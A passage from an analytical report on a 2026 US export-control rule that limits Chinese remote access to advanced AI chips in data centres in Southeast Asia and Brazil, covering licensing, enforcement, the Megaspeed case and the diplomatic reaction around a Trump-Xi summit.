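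The operator must "obtain" a licence within the 90 days, which on a plain reading means that applying is not enough. BIS's regulations generally allow it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day might still not have a licence by the deadline. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. It is accepting comments until 19 January, only four weeks before the deadline, so operators cannot count on an amendment in time.

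Qualifying shipments that were already in transit on 19 November get a shorter grace period of 30 days to arrive. The deadline is Monday 21 December because the thirtieth day is a Saturday.

Markets reacted before February. Nanos and colleagues wrote that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis sells data on this industry to investors and has not publicly shown how it reached the figure. Some of those projects might also have stalled anyway after the news about Megaspeed. But lenders have good reason to hesitate over a data centre whose main tenant may have to leave in February.

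### Was it legal before?

Operators also have to worry about what they did before November, because BIS may regard some of their earlier projects as violations. Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS made a series of "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the October 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents from one section of the regulations to another. So when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the older requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, quoted BIS as saying that it had "received questions" about this.

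On 31 May 2026, about a year after the announcement, BIS stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters did need a licence and had needed one since 2023.

BIS has the stronger argument here, at least on substance. The requirement was more than a year old when the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, and few exporters can have believed that the Trump administration meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy whatever they liked. An exporter could reply that the government had announced it would not enforce the rule, that the requirement was by then part of it, and that companies should not have to guess which parts of an abandoned regulation still apply. That might not persuade a court that the requirement had lapsed, but it could help the exporter argue for a lighter penalty.

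None of this settles the harder case, in which the buyer was not Chinese but its tenant was. The May 2026 guidance covers exports "to" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. In the preamble to the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the existing requirement as covering exports "for" such companies, and called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The change in wording may be accidental, but "for", read literally, could cover chips that a Malaysian company bought because a Chinese tenant had ordered them.

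That reading would be more reasonable if a data centre had a single Chinese tenant that chose the servers, paid for them in advance and decided what ran on them. The Malaysian company's name would be on the invoice, but the tenant would have nearly everything an owner would want. The *New York Times* had already noted in 2025 that a rental might be unlawful if the data centre company was acting on a Chinese company's behalf.

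Operators can counter with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which they could reasonably have relied. They can also ask why BIS needed section 744.24 if the old rules already covered these projects. BIS could answer that it wrote the new section for ordinary cloud rentals, in which a customer shares a data centre with many others, and that a building full of chips for one Chinese tenant was always a sale disguised as a rental. The dispute would then depend on the contracts behind each project.

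The rule puts some operators in a difficult position before 17 February. To apply for a licence, a company has to tell BIS that it has been supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold. BIS could use the application to build a case if it thinks the original purchase of the chips was unlawful. A company that keeps the customer without applying risks losing access to American chips. Ending the contract avoids the need for a licence, but the customer may sue, and the original purchase could still be investigated.

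Megaspeed could be an early test of BIS's wider reading, which might let investigators pursue the company without showing that it was secretly Chinese or that any chip reached China. They would still need evidence of how and for whom it bought the chips. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that Megaspeed wilfully broke the law at a time when BIS's published opinions supported renting out computing power.

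## Licences for five countries, checks on chipmakers and the problem of enforcement

Section 744.24 only works if someone in the supply chain knows, or ought to know, that a data centre will serve Chinese customers. In the same rule, BIS now also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, whatever they know about the buyer.

### Licences for five countries

The five countries are Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Since 19 November, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips to them, or transfers chips within them, has needed a licence. Morrison Foerster noted that the requirement also covers related software and technology.

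This kind of control lets BIS learn of a sale before the chips leave. A server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Johor never passes through American customs, so BIS might previously have learned of it only months later, from trade data or a tip. Under the new rule, suppliers would have needed BIS's permission for every shipment to Megaspeed in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. It calls that risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. The second description is a stronger accusation, because a country could have more smuggling than most and still be an acceptable risk. The summary gives no figures or cases for any of the five.

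The four Southeast Asian countries are easy to explain. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, data centres in Malaysia and a subsidiary in Indonesia, and US officials reportedly suspect that a Thai company helped get chips to Alibaba. Brazil's inclusion and India's absence are harder to explain. The research group C4ADS found diverted shipments through India as well as Malaysia and Vietnam, and India, unlike Vietnam, did not already need a licence under the 2023 controls. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that it can't publish, or the administration may have spared India for diplomatic reasons.

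Any fixed list also gives smugglers a reason to move to a neighbouring country that isn't on it. BIS anticipated this by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Because only one of them has to be consulted, the secretary could add a country quickly. This helps against smuggling, but it also means an investor planning a data centre in the Philippines cannot be sure of getting chips for it next year.

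#### The exclusion for American companies

Suppliers do not need the five-country licence to ship chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Accounts differ on who must report these shipments to BIS. Stan (2026) wrote in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the American companies must file monthly reports. Morrison Foerster puts the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The law firm is more likely to be right, as it was advising clients who have to comply.

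If Microsoft and a Singaporean competitor each order 1,000 B200s for data centres in Singapore, Microsoft can take delivery as soon as the servers are ready, while the competitor's supplier has to wait for a BIS licence. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) called this a "two-tier operating environment" that favours Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google over local operators. A customer that needs computing power by a fixed date may well choose the American company even if it charges more.

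The exclusion can be defended on security grounds, because American prosecutors can reach Microsoft's executives and records much more easily than those of a private company in Singapore, and BIS will at least know from the reports where the chips went. American cloud companies are also still subject to section 744.24, so Microsoft would need a licence, like anyone else, to rent ByteDance more than 12 million TPP from a data centre in Johor.

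The exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, so selling them through an American company does not remove the need for a licence. Aivres, the California company that supplied most of Megaspeed's Malaysian equipment, would now need a licence for those sales because Megaspeed was the buyer. The same test could hurt American data centre landlords such as Digital Realty, which houses servers that belong to its customers. A Singaporean customer would presumably still need a licence for the chips it installed there, even though its landlord is American.

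Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, responded cautiously on 17 November. "It's still an interim rule," she said (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). BIS could still amend the rule, but it took effect two days later. Garekar wrote that it would start 90 days after publication, but that is the licence deadline for existing data centres.

### Checks on foundries and packagers

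A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and pay a foreign foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. Packagers then enclose the bare pieces of silicon, called dies, and connect them so they can go into a machine. A foundry or packager may handle an AI processor without knowing what it is for, particularly if the customer is a small company that describes it as something else.

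The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) a few months after chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese design company reportedly turned up in Huawei's AI processors. The rule covers advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that BIS presumes such a chip falls under 3A090.a, its stricter class of AI chips, and that its designer meant it for data centres. The foundry or packager must overcome that presumption before it can treat the chip as an ordinary one.

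There were three ways to do this. The first was for the chip's designer to be "approved", meaning that BIS had vetted it, or "authorized", a temporary status while it sought approval. The other two were for a foundry that did its own packaging outside China, or a packager that BIS had approved, to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion. The packager had to confirm the count because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and join them into one large processor.

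In November, BIS reduced the routes open to designers that are neither approved nor authorized if they or their ultimate parents are based in countries where AI chips require a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The change must therefore have removed at least one of the two routes that rely on counting transistors.

A start-up in Singapore might design a network-switch chip with 20 billion transistors and have TSMC make and package it in Taiwan. Before the rule, TSMC could have shipped the chip after confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. If BIS has closed that route to Singaporean designers, the start-up would have to use any remaining route or seek approval from BIS. Otherwise, TSMC would have to treat the chip as an AI processor, which now needs a licence to enter Singapore. A German company with an identical design could still rely on the transistor count.

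BIS is stricter with the start-up, even though its chip is no more dangerous than the German one, because it is worried about who is behind the designer. A Chinese company could set up a design office in Singapore, divide a large processor into dies that each look harmless and find a packager willing to report a false count. The approval process lets officials examine the designer itself.

In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the application deadline for designers seeking approval to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant may count as authorized for 180 days. Designers that learned on 19 November that they needed approved status had only six weeks to apply. Chipmakers had already found the original checks complicated and sent BIS a list of questions about them in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025).

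### What survives of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also used the November rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement for chips, several exceptions to it and the controls on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Biden's officials had wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving companies and countries that accepted security conditions access to the best models and large numbers of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

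The replacement is narrower. BIS again requires licences for the countries on its older lists, which include China and other arms-embargoed countries, and has added the five. All five were in the middle tier of Biden's scheme, as were India, Poland and Switzerland. Suppliers no longer need a licence for those three unless the chips are for a Chinese company or its tenants.

Two parts of the old rule survive. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive restricted items to develop, make or store chips. The exception could matter in Malaysia, which packages and tests a large share of the world's chips and would otherwise need many more licences.

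The other surviving provision is more important. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the foreign direct product rule, which gives BIS its power over foreign-made chips, to advanced chips sent to any destination, and BIS has kept that extension. Without it, BIS would have had a much weaker claim to control a Taiwanese-made server bound for Johor or São Paulo, and the five-country licence might have applied mainly to goods from the United States.

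### A Singapore buyer with a hidden Chinese parent

Suppose a company in Singapore orders 1,000 B200s from a Taiwanese server maker. Nominees hold the Singapore company's shares for an AI developer in Hangzhou, and nobody tells the server maker. The chips have a combined TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold in section 744.24.

| Step | Licence requirement | Who needs the licence | Must they know about the Chinese parent? |
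|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Five-country licence | Server maker | No |
| Purchase | October 2023 rule on Chinese parents | Server maker | Apparently not |
| Resale in Singapore or to Malaysia | Five-country licence | Singapore company | No |
| Resale to China | Older controls on China | Singapore company | No |
| Renting 334 or more to the parent | Section 744.24 | Singapore company | Yes, and it does |

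At purchase, the server maker needs a licence because the chips are going to Singapore, whatever it believes about the buyer. BIS can generally fine an exporter for an unlicensed shipment without proving intent. The hidden parent also triggers the October 2023 requirement, which BIS describes in the preamble without mentioning "knowledge", a word it does use for section 744.24. Still, a server maker deceived by the buyer would have a good case for leniency, particularly if it had applied for the Singapore licence and BIS had also missed the parent.

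Section 744.24 could also apply at this stage, but only if the server maker had "knowledge" of who would use the chips.

If the Singapore company resells the chips, it legally becomes the exporter. It needs a licence to sell to another buyer in Singapore or a data centre in Malaysia, because both countries are listed. Selling to a company in Tokyo would not require a licence because of the destination, but the seller would still need one if the buyer had a Chinese parent or planned to rent enough of the chips to Chinese customers. Shipping the chips to Hangzhou would break the controls on China that Megaspeed is suspected of evading.

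The rental is the simplest case because the company can't plausibly deny knowing who its parent is. It needs a licence before it provides access to the 334th chip. It could stay under the threshold by giving the parent access to only 300 chips, but that would not make the original purchase lawful, because the October 2023 requirement depends on who the parent is, not how many chips it uses.

The five-country licence makes the biggest difference to this company. Before November, it had to deceive only its supplier. Now the supplier has to describe the sale to BIS, so the company has to deceive officials too, and lying to them is a separate offence. But if BIS accepts the story and grants the licence, the supplier is likely to ask fewer questions about a customer the government has cleared.

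BIS has another rule for hidden ownership, which would extend its entity-list restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, but the rule has been suspended for a year. On 9 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension matters little for advanced chips, because a Chinese parent already triggers a licence requirement whether or not it is on the list. It could matter for weaker chips and ordinary servers, which a listed company's subsidiary may still be able to buy.

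### Whether BIS can enforce it

BIS now has to review applications for shipments to five countries, find out who is behind the applicants and check later that nobody has moved the chips or let a new tenant use them. Its record with Megaspeed is discouraging. Commerce is not known to have restricted the company even after an official saw the boxes in Johor, so more paperwork might not have changed the result.

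The agency also has to enforce a rule that it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, told Stan. Outsiders may have written a tougher rule than BIS would have, and may have paid less attention to how many people are needed to run it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists enforcement capacity among the doubts about the rule, along with compliance costs and the choice of countries.

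Supporters could reply that the rule moves much of the work from BIS to companies, which risk losing access to American chips if they do it badly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", but did not say how BIS would find the staff to enforce it.

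Companies may not be able to do the work either. Garekar wrote that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' direct and indirect ownership to make sure that none is a front for a Chinese parent. Even Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, did not establish who controlled Megaspeed when it checked. A small operator with a few dozen clients is unlikely to do better, especially since clients that hide their ownership are likely to have convincing paperwork.

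Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these rules will cost. In its notice extending the suspension of the affiliates rule, BIS estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That may be accurate for the form itself, but tracing a client's shareholders through the British Virgin Islands takes longer. A data centre operator that waits three months for a licence also has to pay for an empty building. American cloud companies don't have to wait for licences in the five countries, so most of that cost falls on their competitors.

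### How the governments responded

BIS will also monitor which of the countries "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more licences or downgrade their status in the US export control system. It could put foreign companies involved in evasion on the entity list or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports.

An import restriction would be an unusually broad punishment for smuggled chips, because it could hurt exporters that have never handled one. BIS does not define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. The term presumably covers a government that ignores a warning, but it is less clear whether it covers one that investigates and finds too little evidence to charge anyone, as happened when Singapore investigated Alice Huang.

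That ambiguity is particularly awkward for Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls. Two of its ministries said within hours that they "do not condone" companies that use their association with Singapore to get round foreign laws, "including export controls", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They promised to act against companies that break Singapore's own laws, but Singapore may have no grounds to prosecute a company that tells its customs the truth and breaks only American law.

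Singapore did not publicly oppose the rule. The ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials, and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, also said that talks with Washington were under way and that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing. Trusted access sounds much like what the AI Diffusion Rule had offered vetted companies, so Singapore may be asking for a version of something that BIS repealed in the same document as the new rule.

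Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to become a hub for shipping American chips on to China. She promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment, Ang reported.

Indonesia has taken some enforcement action. Earlier in 2026, its officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without their processors. The finding makes it less likely that the chips apparently missing from Malaysia were running in Indonesia, though Megaspeed could have kept them at another site there.

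On 13 November, three days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country and, if so, whether that was legal. The findings could do more than the rule to establish where Megaspeed's chips went. They could also embarrass Malaysia, because proof that chips had left illegally would support the American claim that the country is a diversion risk.

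Garekar saw a possible conflict between the rule and Washington's wider technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia. The administration wants the region to build on American technology, and BIS repeated in its press release that it was committed to promoting global adoption. The exclusion reduces the conflict, since a Malaysian bank that rents from Amazon still uses American chips, but it does little for a government that wants its own companies to own the data centres.

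#### Comments on the rule

Governments and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson cites the American Action Forum, a policy research group, which says agencies often reserve interim final rules for "emergencies and other times of need".

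BIS had described Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in January 2025, so remote access was hardly a sudden emergency. But BIS did have a practical reason to avoid giving notice. Megaspeed had reportedly rushed to buy chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, and two months of public debate would have given other buyers time to do the same.

Companies commenting on the rule can file confidential information alongside a public version. The public docket, BIS-2026-0628, may therefore lack the customer lists and sales figures that would best show whom the rule affects.

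## China's response and the timing of the rule

Beijing condemned the remote access rule twice on 17 November, two days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. At a regular briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, and promised necessary measures to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also said the rule went against what the two governments had agreed.

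"Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for the use of American law against conduct outside the United States. The complaint has some substance, because a Malaysian company may now need Washington's permission to rent out computers in Johor. But China tried much the same thing with its rare earth controls of October 2025, which would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material.

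The Commerce Ministry's statement that evening was tougher. "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures," a spokesperson said, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to return to consultation. Chinese spokespeople routinely promise "necessary measures," but this ministry runs China's export controls and could carry out its threat.

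The ministry did not say what would count as insisting. Tang (2026) wrote in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule took effect immediately, but it took effect on 19 November. Washington therefore had two days to withdraw or delay it but did neither, so on a literal reading the ministry's condition was met on the day of the Trump-Xi talks.

The ministry had been milder in June, after BIS stated that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips. Its spokesperson He Yongqian urged the United States to "correct its erroneous practices" but made no threats, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). One reason for the difference may be that many Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad legally and had more to lose. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*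 (Stan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power.

No countermeasure had become public by the end of November. Five days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Ministry renewed a concession on critical minerals that it could have let expire.

### The minerals deadline

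In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, weapons and advanced machinery, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium.

After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing could therefore retaliate by letting the suspension expire, without designing or announcing a new measure.

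Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps supplying critical minerals. The bargain is hard to enforce because each side can decide for itself what the other promised. Chinese officials could argue that the remote access rule broke Washington's side of the bargain. American officials complained that Chinese shipments of rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

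On 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China still bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes the researcher Zhou Mi as calling the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Zhou works for the ministry's research academy, so this is close to an official explanation.

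The two-month minerals extension is much shorter than the original year, but the dates suggest that it was not punishment for the chip rule. On 9 November, a week before the rule came out, China had extended several other parts of the truce by two months, including its suspensions of extra tariffs and port fees, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. It gave American companies the same two months on rare earths. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) also thought the minerals extension roughly matched the timing of the truce.

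The new date still suits Beijing. BIS has suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies only until 10 January, 17 days before China has to decide about the minerals, so China will first see whether Washington has renewed that concession. But it will have to decide before it knows how BIS treats existing data centres with Chinese tenants, which have until 17 February to get licences.

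China had reasons to hold back. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at a G20 summit, and The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubted before the talks that Beijing would react strongly. He argued that its more influential officials want to wean China off Nvidia's chips altogether (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). Such officials might privately welcome a rule that makes those chips harder to rent.

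Beijing could also retaliate without announcing it. Chinese officials can delay individual export licences for magnets or gallium, and an American buyer would see only a late delivery. American officials were already complaining about slow shipments before the rule came out, so it would be hard to attribute a further delay to the rule.

### Why the rule came out as Trump left for Asia

BIS released the rule on Monday 16 November, the day Trump set off for the Philippines and China. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said it would help advanced chips reach American AI firms instead of "Chinese shell companies". That is a reason for the rule, but it doesn't explain why BIS released it that day.

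#### Pressure before a summit

Trump "often unleashes punitive tech threats or action" before meetings with Xi, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026). The best example is the run-up to their Busan meeting. On 29 September 2025, a month beforehand, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China greatly widened the rare earth controls it had introduced in April. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and export controls on critical software.

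After the leaders met, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year. The rule had been in effect for about six weeks. China suspended its October controls, and it extended that suspension again this November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump's software controls never took effect.

Washington may have introduced the affiliates rule to have something to trade away, in which case the tactic succeeded. But American officials may instead have wanted to keep the rule and given it up because China retaliated more strongly than they expected, which would have led to the same outcome.

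The habit of issuing measures to add pressure before talks is less obvious in 2026. Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May, and BIS published its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries on 31 May, more than two weeks too late to serve that purpose. China protested, and the guidance stayed in force.

Beijing seems to have expected Washington to use new restrictions as bargaining leverage in November. Chinese experts quoted by Ma on 9 November were already urging Washington to stop doing so.

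Trump's remarks are the main reason to doubt that he planned to use the rule as a threat in the negotiation. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he told reporters as he left the White House, adding that he understood both sides and would make a decision. Waldvogel and colleagues present this as Trump softening the blow of the new rule. Tang connects it to the narrower question of why Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. On either reading, the comment would be odd if Trump was about to use the rule as a threat. He may have wanted to seem reasonable while his officials looked dangerous, though there is no public evidence that he planned this.

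#### The smuggling reports

Reuters also offered a domestic explanation, writing that the Commerce Department was "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had turned a blind eye to chip smuggling.

The Commerce Department needed to show that it was acting. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, checked the Federal Register and found that no companies had been added to the entity list for over a year. Their sources said that Lutnick had spent that year undoing other officials' efforts to act against Megaspeed. Commerce denies that the confrontation in their headline took place. About four days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said that the rule could help the department answer criticism. Late on the day of the release, Commerce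 and the Justice Department issued their joint account of the Megaspeed investigation, which looks like part of the same effort to answer critics.

The rule brought some political reward. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed it within hours. According to the committee, he said the rule "sends a message to the CCP" that America is serious about closing loopholes, and that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." That claim is defensible because the H200 is no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip, but the administration had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to China.

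The press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security weakens this explanation. It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. An agency trying to prove that it had become more alert would normally claim to have written its own rule.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording of the press release suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". McGuire was judging from outside the department, but other reporting also suggests reluctance. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further chip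 restrictions, and Lutnick had resisted because he feared a trade war.

If that is right, Trump was keener on restrictions in private than he sounded on the White House lawn. It would also mean that the scandal mattered because it weakened Lutnick. He had been able to hold off the Treasury and the National Security Council while few people outside government had heard of Megaspeed. By mid-November he was answering for it in public and was in a poor position to block anything.

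The authorship line might also have been meant for Beijing. Lutnick boarded Air Force One that Monday with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for a week of trade talks. A commerce secretary worried about provoking China had some reason to let his hosts know that other people had written the rule. Commerce has not explained the wording.

#### A rule already in preparation

Work on the rule began before the scandal. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, published in late August, describes a small group working on it in the preceding weeks. The first *Times* report on Alice Huang came about two months later. By late August, a US agency was also studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia's chips abroad. Latham & Watkins noted that the House had passed its own remote access bill on 12 January, so pressure from Congress for such a rule also predated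 the scandal.

This explains why BIS had a text to publish, but not why it published it on 16 November. No known legal deadline fell on that date, and BIS sometimes moves slowly, as when it took eighteen months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would.

The rule also shows signs of haste, such as ambiguity about how to count several Chinese customers and a licence deadline that leaves BIS little time to decide. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally anticipated some of the changes but not others, which "will have major implications for a broad set of industries". This evidence is not conclusive, because new regulations often have unresolved details and officials may keep parts of a rule quiet to prevent stockpiling, but it is consistent with a slow-moving draft that suddenly had to be ready.

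The most likely explanation for the timing is that officials had been preparing the rule since the summer and the scandal let them get it past Lutnick. The argument that they timed it to precede the summit is weaker because it relies mostly on what happened before the Busan meeting.

Still, Trump would be away for only a week, and officials who put the Shenzhen talks first could have held the rule until he returned. They knew the risk, because they were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Either they judged that Xi would not wreck the truce over rented chips, or they thought another week of headlines about Megaspeed would hurt them more.

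## What was said about Huang and chip sales at and after the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the trade truce beyond its January expiry, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi called more broadly on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

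Xi's remarks on trade and AI, as Xinhua reported them, do not mention Huang, espionage or the remote access rule. The omission is weak evidence of what the two men discussed, because Beijing uses these accounts to publicise its own positions and had no reason to repeat an allegation that its Foreign Ministry had called a smear. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the rule two days earlier, so Xi may have had it in mind when he asked in general terms that the two sides "address each other's concerns" on trade (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

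Trump and Bessent did talk about Huang, in television interviews between 18 and 23 November. Their accounts conflict.

### Whether Trump and Xi talked about Huang

Trump spoke first, in an interview for Fox News' *The Ingraham Angle*. He said of Huang's situation, "We did not discuss it," then added, "I might have referred to it just briefly because it's such a tragedy" (AsiaOne, *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'*, 2026).

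Fox broadcast the interview on the evening of Wednesday 18 November, when it was already Thursday morning in Shenzhen. Trump was describing a dinner with Xi and said the two had talked about AI "the whole evening". He had almost certainly recorded the interview before the formal talks on the 19th, so his statement is not evidence of what happened in them.

On Friday 20 November, after Bessent had returned from Asia, CNBC asked him whether Huang had come up in the talks with China. He replied "No" and did not elaborate, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Was Not Mentioned in Latest Talks With China* (2026).

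Trump contradicted him three days later, on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. "We talked about Jensen," he told CNBC's Eamon Javers in an interview reposted as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He said he had spoken with Xi "at length" about Huang, and that Xi did not really know Huang but called him a brilliant man.

Trump's two statements are compatible if he mentioned Huang in passing at dinner on Wednesday and discussed him more fully on Thursday. Bessent's "No" is harder to reconcile with them. He may have missed part of the conversation, taken the question to be about the scandal rather than Huang's talent as a chip designer, or wanted to close the subject.

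Trump's later version may be unreliable. By 23 November he was defending Huang's return by saying "we have to protect our geniuses", and praise from Xi helped that argument. On 20 November, when he called for Huang to get a "second chance", he said Xi had complimented American success in AI (Combs, 2026, *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'*). It is also a little odd that Xi would know so little about Huang, who had travelled to Beijing with Trump in May and attended the White House dinner for Xi in September.

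Still, Trump was in the room, and he said twice that he had brought Huang up, though the first time he said only that he "might have". His account is better evidence than one word from his treasury secretary. He did not say in either interview that he had asked Xi about the spying allegation.

### What the denials cover

EconoTimes applied Bessent's answer to the administration's latest talks with Chinese officials, but *JAV iždo sekretorius* (2026), Lrytas' Lithuanian report of the same interview, applied it only to the talks between Trump and Xi.

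The leaders' meeting was a small part of the contact between the two governments that week, because Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had gone to Asia for a week of trade talks. On the narrow reading, Bessent's answer leaves open whether his and Lutnick's Chinese counterparts asked about Nvidia. Even on the wide reading, he could speak only for conversations he knew about. If American intelligence officers had complained to the Ministry of State Security about Alice Huang, they would not necessarily have told the Treasury.

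Silence between the leaders would also be weak evidence about whether the allegation is true. Trump wanted to preserve a truce and protect a friend. Xi had nothing to gain from raising the subject, and if Trump had raised it, Xi would presumably have repeated his Foreign Ministry's denial. Even a long conversation about the case might therefore have produced no new evidence.

Trump's comments on the intelligence were inconsistent. He told reporters that Huang had had no idea the woman was a spy, but nine days later he told Fox, "I haven't heard that she was a spy." The *New York Times* had reported a conclusion that the woman, Alice Huang, was an asset. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne was more cautious, citing sources who said US intelligence was still trying to determine what ties she had to China's security ministry and what she might have passed on. Both reports could be accurate if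 officials were confident that she had a relationship with the ministry but unsure what it involved.

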